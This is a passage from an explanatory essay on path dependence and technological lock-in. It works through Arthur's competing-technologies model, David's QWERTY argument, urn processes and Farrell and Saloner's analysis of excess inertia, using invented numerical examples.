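# Path Dependence, Technological Paradigms and the Lock-in of Inferior Technologies and Practices

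## What are path dependence and lock-in?

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences. Such a process can reach lock-in, a state in which no user would gain by being the only one to abandon the prevailing option, even with a small incentive to switch. The economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David developed the two concepts in the 1980s to explain why technologies and conventions sometimes remain in use after the circumstances that first favoured them have passed. Other scholars have since applied both ideas to laws, health insurance, the location of cities and the fortunes of countries.

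Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives a simple illustration. Cars arrive on an island at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no built-in preference, so at first some keep left and some keep right. But each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, and once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too, until everyone drives on the same side. Nobody could have predicted which side it would be, even knowing exactly what the drivers wanted. A dog running into the road or the timing of a traffic light might have decided the outcome. Arthur calls these "small events", meaning only that an observer of the situation would not know about them.

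People who tell stories like this often treat three separate claims as one: that history mattered, that the outcome is now hard to leave, and that it is worse than some alternative. The island example supports the first two but doesn't show whether the third is true.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual result. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines the term more strictly, reserving it for processes that are not "ergodic". An ergodic process eventually escapes the influence of its past and settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it began.

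The stricter version matters because it is easy to show that one event led to another and much harder to show that the long run would have been different. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, gives an example from early Stuart England, where men took turns holding elected office. Who held a seat depended on who had held it before, so history mattered each time, but over a long period each eligible man held it about equally often, whoever went first.

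The claim that an outcome is hard to leave concerns the present. Once all the islanders drive on the left, a modest payment to individual drivers to try the right would achieve nothing, and a government that wanted a change would need some other means. David compares lock-in to a region that traps whatever enters it until some outside force or shock intervenes. Lock-in in this sense can end. He points to American telecommunications, where microwave transmission, arriving in the 1950s, undermined a regulatory regime that had itself emerged by a path-dependent route. (Writers on the long-term future also use "lock-in" for a feature of civilisation that lasts for centuries or longer, which is a different and much larger claim.)

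Whether the outcome is worse than an alternative is a separate question. Arthur writes only that the winning option need not be the better one. Left and right are, as far as anyone knows, equally good, so the islanders have lost nothing. David insists that systems can lock in to an arrangement that is the best available, one that is as good as any other, or one that everybody would have wished to avoid. But an encyclopedia entry hosted by FindLaw defines lock-in as lock-in to something bad, "or at least a lock-out of something better". Under that definition, one has to prove that an outcome is inferior before calling it lock-in, and a dispute about whether lock-in is common easily becomes a dispute about what the word means. The neutral sense is more useful because it lets one ask first whether users are stuck and then whether they are worse off for it. On the second question, Stan Liebowitz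 and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of David and Arthur, sort path dependence into three degrees according to whether there was a loss and whether anyone could have avoided it.

### Where increasing returns come from

Increasing returns to adoption push the islanders to one side, meaning that each further adopter makes an option more attractive to the next one. Many ordinary goods work the opposite way. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as its use grows because engineers build on the best dam sites first. An early lead for such a good tends to shrink, since the higher price sends the next buyer elsewhere. With increasing returns, an early lead makes further gains more likely, and this can happen for several reasons.

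One source of increasing returns is learning by using. The first buyers of a new car model discover its faults, and the manufacturer corrects them for later buyers. Arthur cites supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once they had accumulated flying time.

Economies of scale lower the average cost of a product by spreading upfront costs over more units. Software is the extreme case. According to strategy+business, Arthur estimated that the programming language Java might have cost Sun Microsystems $200 million to $300 million to develop, after which each additional copy cost next to nothing.

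A network effect is an increasing return that arises because users benefit from others using something compatible. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, and it becomes more useful to its owner with each friend who buys one. Economists generally place learning and production costs on the supply side of a market and network effects on the demand side, as the economic historian Douglas Puffert does in his encyclopedia entry on path dependence. The distinction matters because a supplier may be able to copy a rival's production methods but not its network of users.

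Complementary products add to this. People want an operating system mainly for the programs that run on it. Arthur's *Increasing Returns and the Two Worlds of Business* gives the example of DOS, the operating system of early IBM personal computers. As more people used DOS, software firms wrote more programs for it, which attracted more users and made it less worthwhile for existing users to switch.

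Expectations can also lead to lock-in. Someone choosing between two incompatible games consoles will ask which one is likely to have new games in five years, and if enough buyers make the same guess, it comes true. David (1985) raised the possibility that one system might beat its rivals merely because buyers expected it to. Expectations can also come from shared experience. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that a common history gives people mutually consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without anybody directing them. An islander rounding a blind bend relies on such expectations. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, which sets out the formal model behind much of this literature, finds that rational expectations about later adopters' choices can strengthen the tendency to lock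 in.

### David's three conditions

Increasing returns help an option gain users. Drawing on the history of the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, David named three conditions to explain why an option keeps its users after circumstances change: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale, and what he called the quasi-irreversibility of investment. QWERTY's alleged inferiority has long been disputed.

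Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit one another. A typewriter is worth little to an office without a typist who knows its layout, and the typist's skill is worth little without the machine. David applies economies of scale to the whole system, not just the factory. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, learning QWERTY became a safer choice for typists, and as more typists learned it, the machines became a better purchase. This lowered the cost of using the system for everyone in it. Investments are quasi-irreversible when their owners cannot easily turn them to another use. A trained habit is the clearest case, since nobody can sell it or exchange it for a different one.

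Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows how the conditions work together. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert traces this gauge to the British engineer George Stephenson, who knew it from a small group of coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it when modern railways began. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge.

The gauge survives because railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so new wheels have to fit the old track and new track has to fit the old wheels. A company that did convert everything could no longer run its trains onto its neighbours' lines. Durable equipment alone cannot explain the gauge's survival. Owners often keep old machinery in service because they have already paid for it, but that sort of path dependence ends when the machinery wears out, and none of the gauge-specific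 equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use.

A challenger faces both an installed base and switching costs. The installed base is the users and equipment already committed to an option. For a railway, these are the existing track, the locomotives and wagons, and the companies that own them. The switching cost is the money, time or skill a user loses by changing, which for a railway includes relaying the track. The railway must also get its neighbours to change, and this can be the larger obstacle because no single company controls what the others do.

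### Why nobody leaves alone

An example with invented numbers separates the two obstacles. Suppose many firms use an old standard, but a new one would serve them better if they all adopted it. Switching costs each firm 3. The table shows one firm's payoff, depending on what it and the others do.

| | All other firms keep the old standard | All other firms move to the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps the old standard | 10 | 4 |
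| This firm moves to the new standard | 5 − 3 = 2 | 17 − 3 = 14 |

If every firm moved to the new standard, each would get 14 instead of 10, even after the switching cost. But a firm that moves alone gets 2, so while the others stay, each firm does better by staying too. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone using the new standard is also a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that went back alone would drop from 14 to 4. Either arrangement would last once the firms reached it. The payoffs in the table don't determine which one they reach, but the order of earlier choices can.

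The table also shows why small incentives fail. A subsidy of 5 to any firm that switches raises the payoff to moving alone from 2 to 7, which is still less than the 10 from staying, so nobody moves. The subsidy has to exceed 8 before a lone firm will go first. A credible sign that other firms are moving would work more cheaply. If payoffs change in proportion to the share *p* of other firms that have moved, staying is worth 10 − 6*p* and moving is worth 2 + 12*p*. Moving becomes the better choice once *p* passes 8/18, or about 44 per cent. Above that share, the remaining firms have reason to follow without any subsidy, while below it, a firm that has moved regrets it.

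The result depends on the switching cost. If it rises from 3 to 8, a joint move leaves each firm with 9, less than the 10 it has now. The firms should then keep the old standard, even though the new one is still better in use. So the existence of a better alternative does not show that users would gain by switching to it.

The firms in the original table do not simply agree to move together because, David argues, people usually lack the information that would let a scattered group coordinate on something else. Each may be unsure what the others prefer, or whether they will keep their word. He adds that what led a group into a poor arrangement is not necessarily what keeps it there. A group might choose badly because nobody knew how the options would turn out, then keep its choice even after everybody knows because there are too many people to organise.

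### Increasing returns without path dependence, and the reverse

Many writers equate path dependence with increasing returns because the standard examples of path dependence all involve them. The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, defines path dependence as a social process grounded in increasing returns. Page argues that neither implies the other, using examples of urns filled with coloured balls.

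The usual model is the Polya urn. It starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Each draw makes its colour more likely to be drawn next time, which is a simple form of increasing returns. The long-run mixture can settle at any proportion, depending on the draws. In this model, increasing returns and dependence on history do occur together.

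Page then changes the rules so that the urn starts with four balls, one each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one; green and brown work the same way. Each draw makes its own colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But if red and maroon are counted as one colour and green and brown as another, the process is a Polya urn, and the long-run split between the two pairs depends on the early draws as before. This dependence arises because drawing either colour in a pair makes the other more likely.

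In the opposite case, the urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which slightly raises maroon's share. Drawing brown in round *t* adds 2*t* brown balls, so two in the first round, four in the second and six in the third. Both colours have increasing returns, but brown's are so much stronger that its share approaches 100 per cent whatever the early draws.

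Page makes a finer distinction than most economists do. In the basic Polya urn, the next draw depends on how many balls of each colour have come up so far but not on their order, so he calls it "phat dependent", an anagram he coined, rather than path dependent. The urn is path dependent by David's definition, because its long-run mix of colours depends on its history, and David used a generalised version of it to explain the keyboard.

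Evidence that a technology got cheaper or more useful as it spread does not prove that another could have won, and a lack of such evidence does not prove that history was irrelevant. Page illustrates the second point with American health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from raising pay but let them offer benefits, so employers began to provide health cover. Unions and workers came to expect it, and companies emerged to sell policies to firms instead of individuals. Page thinks it too simple to describe all this as increasing returns to employer insurance, because some of the steps helped employer schemes, others hurt the alternatives, and the expectation of cover became a burden on employers.

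His example for the first point is the early motor car. The costs of petrol, steam and electric cars all fell as they spread, but he thinks petrol had by far the strongest increasing returns, partly because electricity cannot be carried in a can. He writes that if history were rerun a million times, the petrol engine would win every time. He did not test this judgement, and other scholars read the same history differently.

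## How can chance decide which technology wins?

Economists knew long before Arthur that increasing returns could give one firm the whole market. The English economist Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that the market would go to whichever firm first got a good start, but he could not work out which firm that would be. Supply and demand conditions determine the possible outcomes in such a market, but not which one occurs. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns*, a short account on his website, that he realised in the 1980s he could solve this problem by treating the market's growth as a process over time that small random events push one way or the other. Four leading journals rejected his paper on the idea. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it as a working paper in 1983, publication took six years and 14 rewrites.

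### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Each adopter uses the old equipment until it breaks down, then must immediately buy whichever of A and B pays more, and keeps it. Half the adopters are R-agents, who initially prefer A, and half are S-agents, who initially prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so the payoff from each rises with the number of people who have already adopted it.

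The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which each earlier adopter adds 2 to a technology's payoff.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | 20 + 2 × earlier adopters of A | 13 + 2 × earlier adopters of B |
| S-agent | 10 + 2 × earlier adopters of A | 21 + 2 × earlier adopters of B |

Before anyone has adopted either technology, R-agents prefer A by 7 and S-agents prefer B by 11. Each adopter in a technology's lead is worth 2. R-agents therefore switch to B once it is 4 adopters ahead, a lead worth 8, and S-agents switch to A once it is 6 ahead, a lead worth 12.

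Suppose an observer knows all of this except when each person's equipment will break down. To that observer, the next person is as likely to be an R-agent as an S-agent. An R-agent adds one to A's lead and an S-agent subtracts one, so the lead moves up or down as if on the toss of a fair coin. This random walk continues until A is 6 ahead or B is 4 ahead. From then on both types choose the leading technology, and its growing lead gives each new adopter even more reason to choose it. Mathematicians call the two limits absorbing barriers because a walk that reaches one never leaves.

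Every adopter in this model knows the current payoffs and takes the better one, and chance comes in only through the order in which old machines fail. That order can decide which technology wins. In a group of six R-agents and four S-agents, if the R-agents arrive first, A is six adopters ahead when the first S-agent chooses, and all ten adopt A. If the S-agents arrive first, B is four ahead when the first R-agent chooses, and all ten adopt B.

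Other accidents could have the same effect. Arthur suggests a variant in which adoption only raises the chance that someone will improve a technology, so the small events are the discoveries. The 1989 article, quoted in the Snarkmarket blog post *Path-Dependence, Increasing Returns, and Technological Competition*, mentions prototypes that do unexpectedly well, the whims of early developers and political circumstances.

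### Working out the odds

Call A's lead *d*, and let *P*(*d*) be the chance that A eventually wins from that position. Since the next adopter is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one, *P*(*d*) has to equal the average of *P*(*d* + 1) and *P*(*d* − 1). A quantity that always equals the average of its two neighbours changes in equal steps. *P* is 0 when B is 4 ahead and 1 when A is 6 ahead, ten steps apart, so it rises by a tenth at each step:

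*P*(*d*) = (*d* + 4) / 10

At the start the lead is zero, and A's chance of winning is 4/10. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin at a time on fair tosses until one runs out of coins. A is like a player who starts with 4 coins against an opponent with 6.

A similar argument gives the average time to lock-in. Let *T*(*d*) be the expected number of further adopters before the walk reaches a barrier. It equals 1, for the next adopter, plus the average of *T*(*d* + 1) and *T*(*d* − 1), and it is zero at both barriers. The solution is *T*(*d*) = (*d* + 4)(6 − *d*), which is 24 at the start. About 29 per cent of markets have locked in after ten adopters, 90 per cent after fifty and more than 99 per cent after a hundred. An unlimited market could in theory stay open for ever, for instance if R-agents and S-agents strictly alternated, but the probability of its doing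 so is zero.

The formula also shows how much one early arrival matters. If the first adopter is an R-agent, A's chance of winning rises from 40 to 50 per cent, and if it is an S-agent, it falls to 30 per cent. Once A is 6 adopters ahead, no single arrival makes any difference.

For the general case, let *u* be the R-agents' initial preference for A and *v* the S-agents' initial preference for B, and let each earlier adopter add *r* to an R-agent's payoff and *s* to an S-agent's. B wins once its lead exceeds *u*/*r*, and A wins once its lead exceeds *v*/*s*. Treating those two numbers as the barriers gives

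chance that A wins = (*u*/*r*) / (*u*/*r* + *v*/*s*) = *su* / (*su* + *rv*)

In the example this is 14/36, or about 39 per cent. The exact answer is 40 per cent because leads are whole numbers, so the barriers are at 4 and 6 instead of 3.5 and 5.5.

The corresponding formula in the 1983 working paper appears to contain a slip. It has the S-agents' preference in the numerator where the R-agents' should be, and the subtraction that measures this preference is reversed. With the numbers above it gives 2.75, which cannot be a probability. Correcting only the sign gives 22/36, which is the chance that B wins. An online appendix on the model, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, contains a related mistake. Its formula for equal numbers of R-agents and S-agents gives A no chance of winning when A has already reached its winning lead.

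The appendix does give the correct formula for unequal numbers. If a share *p* of arrivals are R-agents and *q* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, A's chance in the example is (1 − *q*⁴)/(1 − *q*¹⁰). With 55 per cent R-agents it is 64 per cent, and with 60 per cent it is 82 per cent. So luck decides the outcome mostly when the groups preferring each technology are close in size, and a moderate difference in size largely settles it in advance.

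Even with equal numbers, the average initial payoff is 15 if everyone adopts A and 17 if everyone adopts B, with the same gain from earlier adopters in both cases. The market therefore locks onto the technology with the lower average payoff in 40 per cent of runs. R-agents still get more from a market locked onto A, so whether that outcome counts as inferior depends partly on whether one adds up different people's gains.

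### How constant and diminishing returns differ

Arthur compares increasing returns with two other cases. Under constant returns, earlier adoptions don't affect payoffs, so R-agents always choose A and S-agents always choose B. The lead is still a random walk, but it has no barriers. Its typical size is about the square root of the number of adopters, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the total as the market grows. After 100 adopters, A's market share is typically within about 5 percentage points of 50%, and after 10,000 it is within about half a point.

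Under diminishing returns, each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next one. If every earlier adopter in the example subtracted 2 instead of adding 2, R-agents would switch to B when A got 4 ahead, and S-agents would switch to A when B got 6 ahead. At either point, called a reflecting barrier, both types choose the technology that is behind, so the lead shrinks. After 1,000 adopters the lead can be at most 6, so each technology has almost exactly half the market, whatever the order of arrival.

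Arthur judges the three cases by four properties. An outcome is efficient if people have not passed over options that would have given them a higher payoff, which is a weaker test than achieving the largest possible total payoff. It is flexible if a small change in one technology's payoff, made at any stage, can still affect someone's later choice. It is predictable if an observer who knows everything except the order in which adopters arrive can forecast market shares, with forecasts that become exact as the market grows. It is ergodic if the order of arrival almost never matters in the long run.

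| | Always efficient | Always flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing returns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing returns | No | No | No | No |

The "no" for flexibility under constant returns is a technicality, since a very small subsidy cannot overcome a fixed preference. But under increasing returns, the subsidy needed to change an agent's choice grows as the leading technology gains adopters. When A first gets 6 ahead, an S-agent gains only 1 by choosing A over B, so a subsidy of 2 would still persuade that agent to choose B. Fifty adopters later, A's advantage is 101, and the same subsidy no longer changes the choice. This is why Arthur advises governments to act early if they act at all.

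An observer can be sure that one technology will take the market, but not which one. The odds can be known, but in the example a forecast that B will win is still wrong four times in ten. Better data on preferences or costs would not help, because the winner depends on when machines happen to break down.

### A worse outcome without any luck

Chance and inefficiency are separate in this theory, and an example with only one type of adopter shows inefficiency without chance. Suppose the payoff from adopting a technology after *n* others have adopted it is 10 + 0.1*n* for A and 4 + 0.3*n* for B. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A, as do the rest of the 100 adopters. Their payoffs total 1,495. If they had all chosen B, the total would have been 1,885.

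Every one of them chose correctly given what the others had done. The trouble is that B only becomes the better technology after a period in which its users do worse. If everyone had gone to B, the first 30 adopters would have lost 93 in total compared with what they got from A, and those who came after them would have gained 483. Arthur traces the failure to the lack of any market through which later adopters could pay earlier ones to try a promising technology. (When an outcome like this deserves to be called a mistake is a matter of dispute among economists.)

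Which technology is better also depends on the size of the market. With 61 adopters, A and B would each have produced a total return of 793, and with fewer than 61, A would have been the better choice. Someone watching the first ten adopters choose A could not have known whether it would turn out to be the worse choice.

Arthur says that none of his illustrative models exactly fits the most common real-world case, in which a technology outlasts the conditions that first favoured it. He cites the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system, both of which engineers chose for sound reasons. In the model, this corresponds to a run of R-agents followed only by S-agents. If there are at least six R-agents, the S-agents all adopt A, although each would have preferred B at the outset. History still determines the result, though chance may have played little part in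 it.

### Urns and market shares

In the random-walk model, adopters respond to how many more users one technology has than the other. In other markets, they may respond to a technology's share of users. For these cases, Arthur worked with Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, mathematicians at the Glushkov Institute in Kiev, on a more general model that starts from Pólya's urn.

Each ball drawn from that urn goes back with another of the same colour, so if the balls are adopters, each new adopter copies one earlier adopter picked at random. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Non-Linear Urn Processes*, point out that when the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, every long-run share of red is equally likely. This is because after *n* draws, every possible number of reds from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1). After two draws, for example, the chance of two reds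 is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, the chance of two blacks is the same, and so is the chance of one of each.

This urn therefore has increasing returns without a tendency to monopoly. The chance that either colour ends up with more than 99 per cent of the balls is only 2 per cent. The red share has no tendency to drift because the chance of adding a red ball always equals the current red share. Each draw changes the share a little, but the changes shrink as the urn fills, until the share hardly moves.

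The starting number of balls matters for the same reason. An urn that begins with 50 balls of each colour usually settles within about 5 percentage points of an even split, while an urn that begins with one of each can settle anywhere. Similarly, chance has most of its influence on a market while the market is small.

Arthur and colleagues then drop the requirement that the chance of adding a red ball equals the red share. Instead, any function *q*(*x*) can give the chance that the next ball is red when the red share is *x*. If the urn holds *n* balls, the expected change in the share is

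(*q*(*x*) − *x*) / (*n* + 1)

The share tends to rise wherever *q*(*x*) is greater than *x* and to fall wherever it is smaller. It can settle only where the two are equal, but not at every such point. If *q* crosses from above *x* to below it as *x* increases, the point is stable, because a share slightly too low tends to rise and one slightly too high tends to fall. If *q* crosses from below to above, the point is unstable, because small disturbances grow. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) had already proved this for two colours in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*. Provided that neither colour is ever certain to come next, the share has a positive chance of settling at a crossing point where the slope of *q* is less than 1, and no chance at one where the slope is greater than 1.

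*Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) describes such results as an extension of the law of large numbers. When a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the share of heads approaches one half, whatever the first few tosses were. In a nonlinear urn, the share of each color also settles, but there may be several values it can settle at, and early draws determine which.

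Suppose each new buyer asks three existing users which product they have and buys the one that at least two of them mention. If a share *x* of users have A, the chance that the next buyer chooses A is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. This equals *x* at 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope at one half is 1.5, which is above 1, so an even split is unstable. If A has 60 per cent of users, the chance that the next buyer chooses it is nearly 65 per cent, and if A has 80 per cent, the chance is nearly 90 per cent. One product ends up with the whole market. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025), a review of the mathematics, reports that the same happens for any odd sample of three or more.

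Whether an early lead lasts depends on how often buyers follow the majority. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022) analyses a market in which each buyer looks at a sample of earlier purchases, buys the majority product with some fixed probability and otherwise buys the other. With samples of three, a lead can last only if buyers follow the majority more than five times in six. If they do so nine times in ten, one product settles at about 85 per cent of the market, and early luck decides which one. If they do so eight times in ten, the market always returns to an even split, because buyers favour the leading product too weakly to preserve its lead.

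Arthur and colleagues illustrate this with the location of industry, assuming that new firms are spin-offs from existing ones. If every spin-off stays in its parent's region, the regions' shares of firms behave like Pólya's urn and can settle at any value. If instead one in ten spin-offs from eastern firms moves west and two in ten from western firms move east, the east's share settles at two-thirds, whatever it was at the start.

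### How much depends on the assumptions?

Arthur's main result also holds for more than two technologies and for unequal numbers of each type of adopter. Payoffs don't have to rise in a straight line, as long as adopters always switch at the same numerical lead. He expected much the same if every adopter had different preferences, although he thought exclusion would then depend on how correlated those preferences were. *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking* (Roedenbeck and Nothnagel, 2008) replaces the model's random draw from two types of adopter, as a step towards finding out when and how lock-in occurs.

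The assumption that technologies keep improving for ever is much harder to relax. In the example, an 11-point preference for B seems large at the start, when payoffs are between 10 and 21. If the market were still open after 1,000 adopters, payoffs would be above 1,000 and the same preference would be about 1 per cent of them. A lead of 503 to 497 would then be enough to lock the market onto A.

Real technologies often stop getting better. Suppose in the example that neither technology improves after its third adopter. B can then never offer an R-agent more than 19, which is less than the 20 that A offers from the start. A can never offer an S-agent more than 16, and B offers 21 from the start. R-agents therefore always choose A and S-agents always choose B, so the technologies share the market equally. If improvement stops after the fifth adopter instead, A can offer an S-agent at most 20,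 still less than 21, so A can never take the whole market. B can do so only if it gets far enough ahead almost immediately, which happens one time in eight; otherwise the two share the market. Arthur acknowledged this exception, noting that when returns level off at different heights, the situation comes to resemble constant returns.

Lock-in can also fail if adopters demand a larger lead as the market grows. If people abandon their preferred technology only when its rival has 60 per cent of the market, the rival needs a lead of 20 after 100 adopters, which is twice the typical distance the random walk has covered by then. After 10,000 adopters it needs a lead of 2,000, which is twenty times the typical distance. Chance might still decide such a market among the first few adopters, but if neither technology has locked in after a while, probably neither will.

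Differences between users can also keep a market divided. Arthur gives the example of two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, which coexisted until the 1920s. Rings were more efficient but needed particular grades of cotton, while mules could handle a wider range. Mills had access to different cotton, so many had a lasting reason to keep the mule.

Arthur's model leaves out prices and assumes that both technologies are open to all, which excludes patented techniques and trade secrets. Ownership could change the outcome in the example with one type of adopter. If a company owned B while A remained free, it could attract the first adopter with a discount of just over 6, the second with just over 5.7, and so on, until B matched A without any discount at the twenty-first adopter. The discounts would cost about 63 in all. After that, B would be the better technology for each new adopter,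 and the company could collect up to 948 from the remaining buyers. An owner with enough money and a correct forecast would therefore have a strong incentive to overcome the inefficiency that Arthur describes. Nobody has that incentive when the better option is an unowned practice or an open standard.

But ownership doesn't always solve the problem. *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology* (Pérez and Ponce, 2013) models firms that compete on price, where a firm that adopts a new technology is at a disadvantage while it learns to use it. The firm needs customers in order to learn, but a rival that expects future profits from keeping it behind may win those customers first. In the model, firms sometimes fail to adopt a technology that would leave some people better off and nobody worse off. They also prefer technologies that pay off sooner over ones with greater social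 value. More competition leads firms to adopt more technologies, so the size of the problem depends on the market.

Finally, Arthur's adopters have no reason to think ahead. Each buys a version whose design never changes, so later adoption cannot affect its value, and nobody can postpone a purchase. If adopters could wait, everyone in the example with one type would want others to go first, since the hundredth adopter of either technology gets far more than the first. Adopters also need to look ahead where there are network effects, because their payoffs then depend on who joins later. An R-agent who expects B to win might choose B when it is only one or two adopters ahead, which would bring the barriers closer together, so fewer chance events would be enough to decide the result.

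## When do users change standards too late, and when too early?

Users deciding whether to leave an established standard have to predict who will follow them, because their gain depends on it. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this decision in the mid-1980s and found that users can err in either direction. With excess inertia, users stay with an old standard although switching together would benefit them overall. With excess momentum, users switch to a new standard although the losses, including those of users left behind, exceed the gains.

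### When everyone agrees and knows it

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) models an industry in which firms decide in turn whether to switch standards, and each has one chance to do so. In the model, the benefits of a shared standard cannot trap the industry in an inferior one if the firms have identical preferences and know each other's payoffs.

The earlier table of invented payoffs shows why. Each firm gets 10 if everyone keeps the old standard and 14 if everyone moves, while a firm that moves alone gets 2 and a firm left behind gets 4. Firms that choose simultaneously can get stuck at 10. Suppose instead that they choose one after another. If all the others have moved, the last firm moves too, since 14 beats 4. The firm before it knows this, so if everyone ahead of it has moved, it gets 14 by moving and at most 10 by staying. The same reasoning,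 called backward induction, applies to each earlier firm, back to the first, which moves because it knows the rest will follow.

With a hundred firms, the argument requires the first to trust that the other ninety-nine will all reason correctly, and that each of them trusts the rest to do so. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that choosing in sequence removes the worst coordination traps "if one trusts long chains of backward induction". Laboratory experiments can test how well real groups manage this.

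The firms also have to agree on which standard is better. In the next table, again with invented numbers, firm 1 prefers the new standard and firm 2 prefers the old one, but both would rather share a standard than use different ones. Firm 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm 2 keeps the old standard | Firm 2 moves to the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps the old standard | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
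| Firm 1 moves to the new standard | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |

If firm 1 decides first, it switches to the new standard, and firm 2 follows because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. If firm 2 decides first, it commits to the old standard, and firm 1 stays for the same reason. The outcome depends on which firm decides first, even though nothing is uncertain. The total payoff is 7 on the new standard and 4 on the old one. Firm 1 could afford to pay firm 2 to switch, but the game doesn't allow such payments.

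### When nobody knows how keen the others are

Farrell and Saloner then suppose that each firm knows how much it would like the new standard but not how much the other firm would. Call a firm's eagerness *i*, and let it be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. One set of payoffs that fits their framework is:

| | The other firm keeps the old standard | The other firm moves |
|---|---|---|
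| This firm keeps the old standard | 0 | −1 |
| This firm moves | 3*i* − 2.5 | 3*i* − 1.5 |

There are two periods. Each firm can move in either one, cannot go back, and can see in the second period what the other did in the first.

A firm that has seen the other move gets 3*i* − 1.5 by following and −1 by staying, so it follows if *i* is above 1/6. A firm that leads therefore has a 5/6 chance of being followed. Its payoff is 1 lower if it isn't followed, so its average payoff from leading is 3*i* − 1.5 − 1/6, or 3*i* − 5/3.

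The alternative is to wait. Suppose that firms lead if their eagerness is above some level *h*. A firm that waits then sees the other move with probability 1 − *h*, in which case it can follow and get 3*i* − 1.5. Otherwise nothing changes and it gets 0. A firm with eagerness exactly *h* must be indifferent between leading and waiting:

3*h* − 5/3 = (1 − *h*)(3*h* − 1.5)

The solution is about 0.59. Firms above 0.59 switch first, those between 1/6 and 0.59 switch only if the other firm does so first, and those below 1/6 never switch.

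Any firm with *i* above 0.5 would gain if both firms moved. But if both are between 0.5 and 0.59, neither moves in the first period, and neither moves in the second because by then it is too late to get the other to follow. Firms below about 0.56 hold back because leading is on average worse than no change. Between 0.56 and 0.59, leading is better than no change, but waiting is better still. A firm at 0.57 expects about 0.04 from leading and 0.09 from waiting.

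This is symmetric inertia, in which both firms favour the change. In asymmetric inertia, one firm opposes the change but would lose less than the other would gain. For example, if the firms' eagerness is 0.58 and 0.45, switching together would give them 0.24 and −0.15, a net gain, but neither switches first.

Firms can overcome symmetric inertia by announcing beforehand whether they favour the change, since two firms that both say yes can then move together. A firm that opposes the change has no reason to claim to support it, because that would only make the other firm more likely to move.

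But an honest no from one firm makes asymmetric inertia worse. The keener firm learns that the other's eagerness is below 0.5, which cuts its chance of being followed from 5/6 to 2/3, so leading is worthwhile only if its own eagerness is above 0.61. Without talking, a firm at 0.60 would have led and a firm at 0.45 would have followed, for a combined gain of 0.15. After talking, neither switches. In this example, talking eliminates symmetric inertia, which otherwise affects about 0.9 per cent of pairs, but raises asymmetric inertia from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent.

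Moving too early is the more common error with these payoffs. When the firms don't talk to each other, about 6 per cent of pairs both move although their combined payoff falls. In another 14 per cent, one firm moves and the other refuses to follow, which always leaves the pair worse off than if neither had moved. The pattern reverses if being left behind costs nothing and moving alone costs 2 instead of 1. No pair then makes a joint move that lowers its combined payoff, but about 39 per cent fail to make one that would raise it. The difference depends on who bears the cost of incompatibility. If the leader bears it, the cost discourages moves that would benefit everyone, but the leader isn't restrained by costs that fall on those left behind.

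### When users arrive gradually

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, apply the same idea to a market in which new users keep arriving. A new standard unexpectedly appears alongside an old one that already has users, and each newcomer permanently chooses one of them. The first people to choose the new standard have few others to share it with. If newcomers keep choosing it, users of the old standard are stranded on a network that has stopped growing. Lai (2009), in *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"*, gives an example from home movies. After Super 8 film came out, people with Standard 8 equipment found it harder to buy supplies, and the makers of Super 8 had no reason to take this into account.

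An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects work. Suppose 1,000 new users arrive each year and discount future benefits at 10 per cent a year. A steady benefit of $1 a year is then worth $10 today, and a benefit that grows by $1 every year is worth $100. The old standard gives each user 60 + *x* dollars a year, where *x* is its number of users in thousands. After 30 years, when it has 30,000 users, a rival appears that gives 10 + 7*x* dollars a year.

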